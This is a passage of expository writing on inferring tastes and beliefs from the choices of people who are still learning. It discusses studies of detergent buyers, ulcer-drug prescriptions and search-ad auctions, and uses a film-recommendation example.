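This makes a practical difference even for someone who has finished learning. Take the film viewer with rewards of 0.8 for thrillers, 0.5 for comedies and 0.4 for dramas, and $\beta = 5$. She watches thrillers 74 percent of the time. If her other choices are mistakes, she gets 0.71 per film on average, and a service that played only thrillers would raise this to 0.80. If they reflect moods that average out to zero for each genre, choosing freely is worth

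$$\frac{1}{5}\ln\big(e^{5\times 0.8}+e^{5\times 0.5}+e^{5\times 0.4}\big) \approx 0.86,$$

and the same service would make her worse off by taking away comedies on the evenings when she wanted one. Her choices fit both interpretations equally well.

### Households that do not yet know the brands

Economists began to estimate tastes and beliefs together because shoppers often buy things they have never tried. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Erdem and Keane, 1996), an influential example, studies purchases of liquid detergent. *Learning Models*, a survey they later wrote with Andrew Ching, describes the data and method in detail. A market research company had recorded the purchases of households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, for three years. In the final year, devices attached to their televisions also recorded which advertisements they saw. Erdem and Keane used the first two years to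 estimate what each household already knew, and fitted the model to the last 51 weeks of data from 167 households. Three of the seven brands were launched during the study, so even experienced shoppers had something to learn.

In the model, a household starts with an expected quality for each brand and a variance for its uncertainty. Each use of a brand gives the household a noisy impression of the true quality and reduces its uncertainty, as each pull of an arm does for a Bayesian bandit learner. Advertisements work in the same way but with a different amount of noise. The model allows for both risk aversion, which makes a household prefer a familiar brand to an unfamiliar one of the same expected quality, and planning ahead, which gives it a reason to try the unfamiliar brand.

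Households that know every brand well have little left to learn, so their choices reveal how they weigh quality against price. Changes in other households' choices as they gain experience then reveal how people learn. But the data did not show clearly what households expected of a brand before trying it. Erdem and Keane therefore assumed that households expected an untried brand to match the average true quality of all the brands, which makes these expectations right on average. A similar assumption about films would rule out the possibility that an audience underrates thrillers as a genre.

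The model also assumes that every household has the same tastes, apart from random variation from week to week. If two households have bought different brands for years, the model can attribute the difference only to their experiences, the advertisements they saw or the prices they faced. If one household simply likes the smell of its detergent, the model will probably treat that preference as learned.

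Erdem and Keane compared their two learning models with a standard model in which shoppers are loyal to whatever they have bought recently. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the loyalty model scored 7,531, the learning model without planning scored 7,384, and the one with planning scored 7,378. The learning models fit better even though they use only the number of past purchases and advertisements, not their order.

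The evidence that households plan ahead is much weaker. The two learning models differ by only 6 points, and the estimated weekly discount factor was 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02. Within the 95 percent margin of error, a reward a year away could be worth anything from about an eighth to nearly eight times as much as one today. The data therefore hardly show whether people tried new detergents in order to learn about them. Erdem and Keane fixed the factor at 0.995 instead of using the estimate.

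The comparison tested how well the models predicted purchases, not whether the inferred tastes were right, because nobody knew how much each household actually valued a brand.

### Learning or different tastes?

A learning model's better fit does not prove that people learned. Suppose 1,000 households buy detergent twice. Half start with brand A and half with brand B, and 80 percent buy the same brand again. Two explanations could produce these figures. The households may all have started with the same tastes and come to prefer the brand they tried first. Or nobody may have learned anything, and half the households always had an 89 percent chance of buying A while the other half had an 11 percent chance.

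A third purchase helps the observer detect learning if each household's tastes are fixed. Without learning, the sequence A, A, B should then be as common as A, B, A, but learning can make one of them more common. If tastes can also drift differently across households, however, the observer can explain any sequence without learning. *Learning Models* cites a general result by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain that an observer who allows people to differ in sufficiently complicated ways never needs to assume that past choices affect later ones. An observer can therefore find evidence of learning only after limiting how much people's tastes may vary.

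People who clearly learn may still not follow Bayes' rule. In one study in the survey, Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch (2011) found that doctors prescribing asthma drugs gave seven to ten times as much weight to feedback from patients who had just switched treatment as to feedback from others. An observer who assumed equal weights could mistake a strong reaction to one patient for a strong preference between drugs.

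Direct evidence of what people perceive can help. Chan, Narasimhan and Xie (2012), also in the survey, combined prescription records with the reasons given for switching drugs, either side effects or lack of effect. A film service could likewise ask a viewer whether she stopped watching thrillers because she disliked one or because she found none that looked interesting.

### Patients and their drugs

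Patients differ in how well a drug suits them, so a model of their choices has to let both tastes and experience vary. *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand* (Crawford and Shum, 2005) studies 34,972 patients in the Rome area who took drugs for ulcers and similar stomach conditions between 1990 and 1992. The data contain 98,634 prescriptions but no record of how the patients felt.

In Crawford and Shum's model, each drug affects a patient's symptoms, which determine how good or bad she feels while taking it, and her chance of recovering and needing no more prescriptions. Both effects vary from patient to patient. The doctor knows neither in advance and chooses drugs in the patient's interest, learning from how she responds. Crawford and Shum infer the effects on symptoms mainly from which drugs patients take, and the effects on recovery from how long treatment lasts.

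According to their estimates, patients learn fast. For ranitidine, the most popular drug, the initial variance of a patient's belief about symptom relief is 2.48, and the variance of a single experience is about 1.00. For a Bayesian learner, one prescription reduces the variance of the belief to $1/(1/2.48 + 1/1.00) \approx 0.71$, a drop of more than 70 percent.

Patients also tend to stay with the drug they are taking. After a prescription for ranitidine, the next was for the same drug 94 percent of the time. The drug may have suited these patients, they may have been afraid to try another, or the doctor may have chosen well from the start. Crawford and Shum allow for good initial choices by dividing patients into four types that the doctor can recognise but the observer cannot.

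Crawford and Shum separate learning from risk aversion by assuming rational expectations, meaning that doctors' initial beliefs about a drug match its actual effects across patients of the same type. An individual patient may respond better or worse than expected, but good and bad surprises are equally likely. Under this assumption, learning alone should not raise the average chance of choosing a drug again after its first use. In the data this chance rises considerably, and they attribute the rise to risk aversion. Their conclusion depends on the assumption, because if doctors were too pessimistic about a drug at first, good surprises would outnumber bad ones and could produce the same rise even without risk aversion.

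Crawford and Shum then used the fitted model to simulate what would happen if patients or doctors had more information or less. Utility is negative because being ill is unpleasant, so values closer to zero are better.

| Simulated situation | Average utility | Ranitidine's share | Combined share of 19 smaller drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | −28.7 | 60.4% | 19.3% |
| Patients know how well each drug suits them | −26.4 | 22.4% | 41.8% |
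| Patients must stay with their first drug | −30.6 | – | – |
| Doctors cannot recognise patient types | −31.9 | 41.6% | 35.4% |

An observer who treated choices as informed preferences would conclude that ranitidine suited most patients best. If the model is right, its share would drop by almost two thirds if patients knew which drug suited them. The size of this drop should be treated with caution because a few patients in the simulation with full information have very long treatments, which probably distort the shares because each prescription counts separately. Patients as a group lose fairly little from their initial ignorance. Their average utility is within 9 percent of what it would be with full information, even though many take a different drug from the one they would choose if informed.

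The model reproduces the average length of treatment well, but it misses much of what happens after the first prescription. The share of the smaller drugs fell from 22.7 percent of first prescriptions to 15.1 percent of second ones in the records, but only from 21.0 to 20.3 percent in the model. This is a weakness in a model of learning, since patients supposedly learn most from their first prescription.

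Crawford and Shum could not check their inferences directly, because they had no record of how well each drug really suited each patient. They point out that the estimated effects on recovery agree with medical evidence that the newer drug, omeprazole, works well. This is weak support, because for the largest group of patients the estimates for omeprazole and ranitidine are almost the same, at 0.015 (standard error 0.005) and 0.014 (standard error 0.003).

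### When the experts are learning too

Omeprazole reached the Italian market in 1990, so it is unreasonable to assume that doctors understood it from the start. Crawford and Shum let doctors' expectations of the drug change every six months and required those expectations to be right only in the last period. For the largest group of patients, the expected effect on recovery rose from −0.007 to 0.015, which suggests that doctors became more optimistic, although the standard errors are large enough that part of the rise could be noise.

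In their study of liver transplants, Hüyük and colleagues infer only what doctors believed, so they don't need to assume that the doctors were eventually right. But transplant records don't include those beliefs. A researcher can test whether the inferred weights predict decisions left out of the fit. She can also simulate doctors with known beliefs and check whether the method recovers them. Neither test shows that real doctors held the inferred beliefs, since different beliefs can lead to the same decisions. Asking doctors in a survey at the time which features mattered most to them would be a more direct check.

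### What an observer has to know in advance

Rawat and Rust's August 2026 review explains why all these studies need such strong assumptions. A person's choices reveal only the differences between her Q-values, which depend on her rewards, her beliefs about where each action leads and how much she discounts the future. With ten states and three actions, her behaviour provides 20 independent probabilities, but her reward function alone contains 30 numbers, and her beliefs contain another 270.

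Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about some of these quantities to estimate others. If they assume that people have rational expectations, they can estimate people's beliefs from what actually happens. Lee and colleagues (2026) instead fixed one reward in their study of serial fiction readers. They assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero, which let them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next.

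Researchers sometimes know the reward and need to infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues treated winning a game as worth 1 and losing it as worth 0. With some restrictions on what players could believe, the researchers could then infer from the direction of the serves how players thought each serve would affect their chances. A film service needs to do the reverse, but the study shows how much easier inference becomes when the goal is clear.

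The review also explains that observing people with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future. Some predictions about new situations are reliable even when the reward remains uncertain. However, Rawat and Rust note that when a person is still learning, the state has to include her current beliefs, which she updates with experience. The observer then needs to know her initial beliefs and how she learns, or needs an assumption that can replace that knowledge.

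### Advertisers with little regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study auctions in which advertisers bid for places next to search results and pay only when someone clicks on their advertisement. Advertisers know how much a click is worth to them, but the search company does not. Economists had usually inferred this value by assuming that the bidders were in equilibrium, each already making the best response to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that advertisers have low regret, meaning that each does nearly as well over time as it would have done with the best single bid.

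Suppose that in every 100 auctions, an advertiser gets ten clicks and pays $5. A higher fixed bid would have brought two more clicks for an extra $3. If the advertiser has no regret about not bidding higher, a click is worth at most $1.50 to it. A lower fixed bid would have lost four clicks and saved $3, so if it has no regret about not bidding lower, a click is worth at least $0.75. If we allow a regret of up to $0.50 per 100 auctions, the range widens to between $0.63 and $1.75.

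In general, let $\Delta P(b')$ and $\Delta C(b')$ be the changes in clicks and cost per auction if the advertiser had always bid $b'$. A value per click $v$ and an average regret of at most $\epsilon$ fit the data together if

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \epsilon \quad \text{for every possible bid } b'.$$

The result is a set of pairs $(v, \epsilon)$, in which a larger regret allows a wider range of values. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. For example, if the higher bid had brought the two extra clicks for only $1, a click would have to be worth at most $0.50 and at least $0.75. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is $0.33 per 100 auctions, which gives a value of $0.67 per click. Nekipelov and colleagues use a similar calculation to choose one value from the set, but they measure regret as a fraction of the best possible payoff.

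This is consistent with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof that low regret reveals only a learner's favourite action, because the observer here has more information. The observer knows the rules of the auction and everyone's bids, and can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost. The value of a click is the only unknown part of the reward. A film service, by contrast, cannot calculate how much a viewer would have enjoyed the films she did not watch.

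Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from the search engine Bing. They chose nine accounts that each had many advertisements and whose advertisers changed their bids often. For about 30 percent of the advertisements in an account, some value explained the bids with almost no regret. The rest required regret of up to about 40 percent, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. On average, advertisers bid about 60 percent of the inferred value.

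These regrets are the smallest that fit the data, so the true ones may be larger. During the week, some advertisers may have changed how much they valued a click, which would look like regret to an observer who assumes a constant value. Many of the bidders were probably bidding programs, since Nekipelov and colleagues picked accounts that seemed likely to use them. The advertisers' true values were unknown, so the Bing data could not show whether the inferred values were right.

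### An auction with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check inferred values against the true ones because they had assigned the true values themselves. They had 120 people play advertisers in groups of five and randomly gave each person a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. Each person took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Half of the groups used the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, which search engines commonly run. The others used a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidding one's true value is always best.

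The participants changed their bids more and more often, even when they knew their value and could simply have bid it. But their regret fell over time, which suggests that they were learning. Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session and compared several methods of inferring values from the rest. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction | Method | Error |
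|---|---|---|
| VCG | Lowest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Lowest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best response to others' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium | 30.6% |

The low-regret assumption worked at least as well as the stronger assumptions, although only its advantage over the equilibrium method was statistically significant. This is good evidence that an observer can infer people's values while they are still adjusting their behaviour. However, the error was still large, at about a quarter, and it varied from person to person.

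In the second half, people with the highest value lost less than 6 percent of what they could have earned with the best fixed bid. People with the lowest value lost more than 50 percent. They would have done best by accepting the worst advertising positions, which were cheap, but they kept bidding for better ones. In the VCG auctions, the error was therefore about 40 percent for the lowest value and only 13 percent for the highest. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the difference cannot be due to the kind of people who received low ones.

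These errors would mislead an observer who wanted to compare people. In the GSP auctions, the low-regret method overestimated the lowest value, 21 coins, by 37 percent on average, giving about 29. It had no clear bias for the highest value, 45 coins. People with the highest value valued a click 2.1 times as much as people with the lowest, but the observer would estimate a ratio of about 1.6.

Half of the participants were not told their value and had to work it out from their earnings. All the methods did somewhat worse on these participants, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. These participants had only one number to learn, and every auction gave them information about it, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who stop trying an option before they know what it is worth.

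Nisan and Noti improved the estimates by averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those that implied less regret. They improved them further by correcting for the tendency of people in low positions to overbid. But they measured this tendency using the true values from the same experiment, which an observer would not have.

Some of the overbidding may not have been a mistake. Nisan and Noti suggest that people with low values may have been frustrated by losing and kept trying to win. If they valued winning itself, their true reward was higher than the number of coins they received, and some of the apparent error in the estimates reflected what they wanted. An experimenter could test this by letting people bid for better positions that earned them no extra coins.
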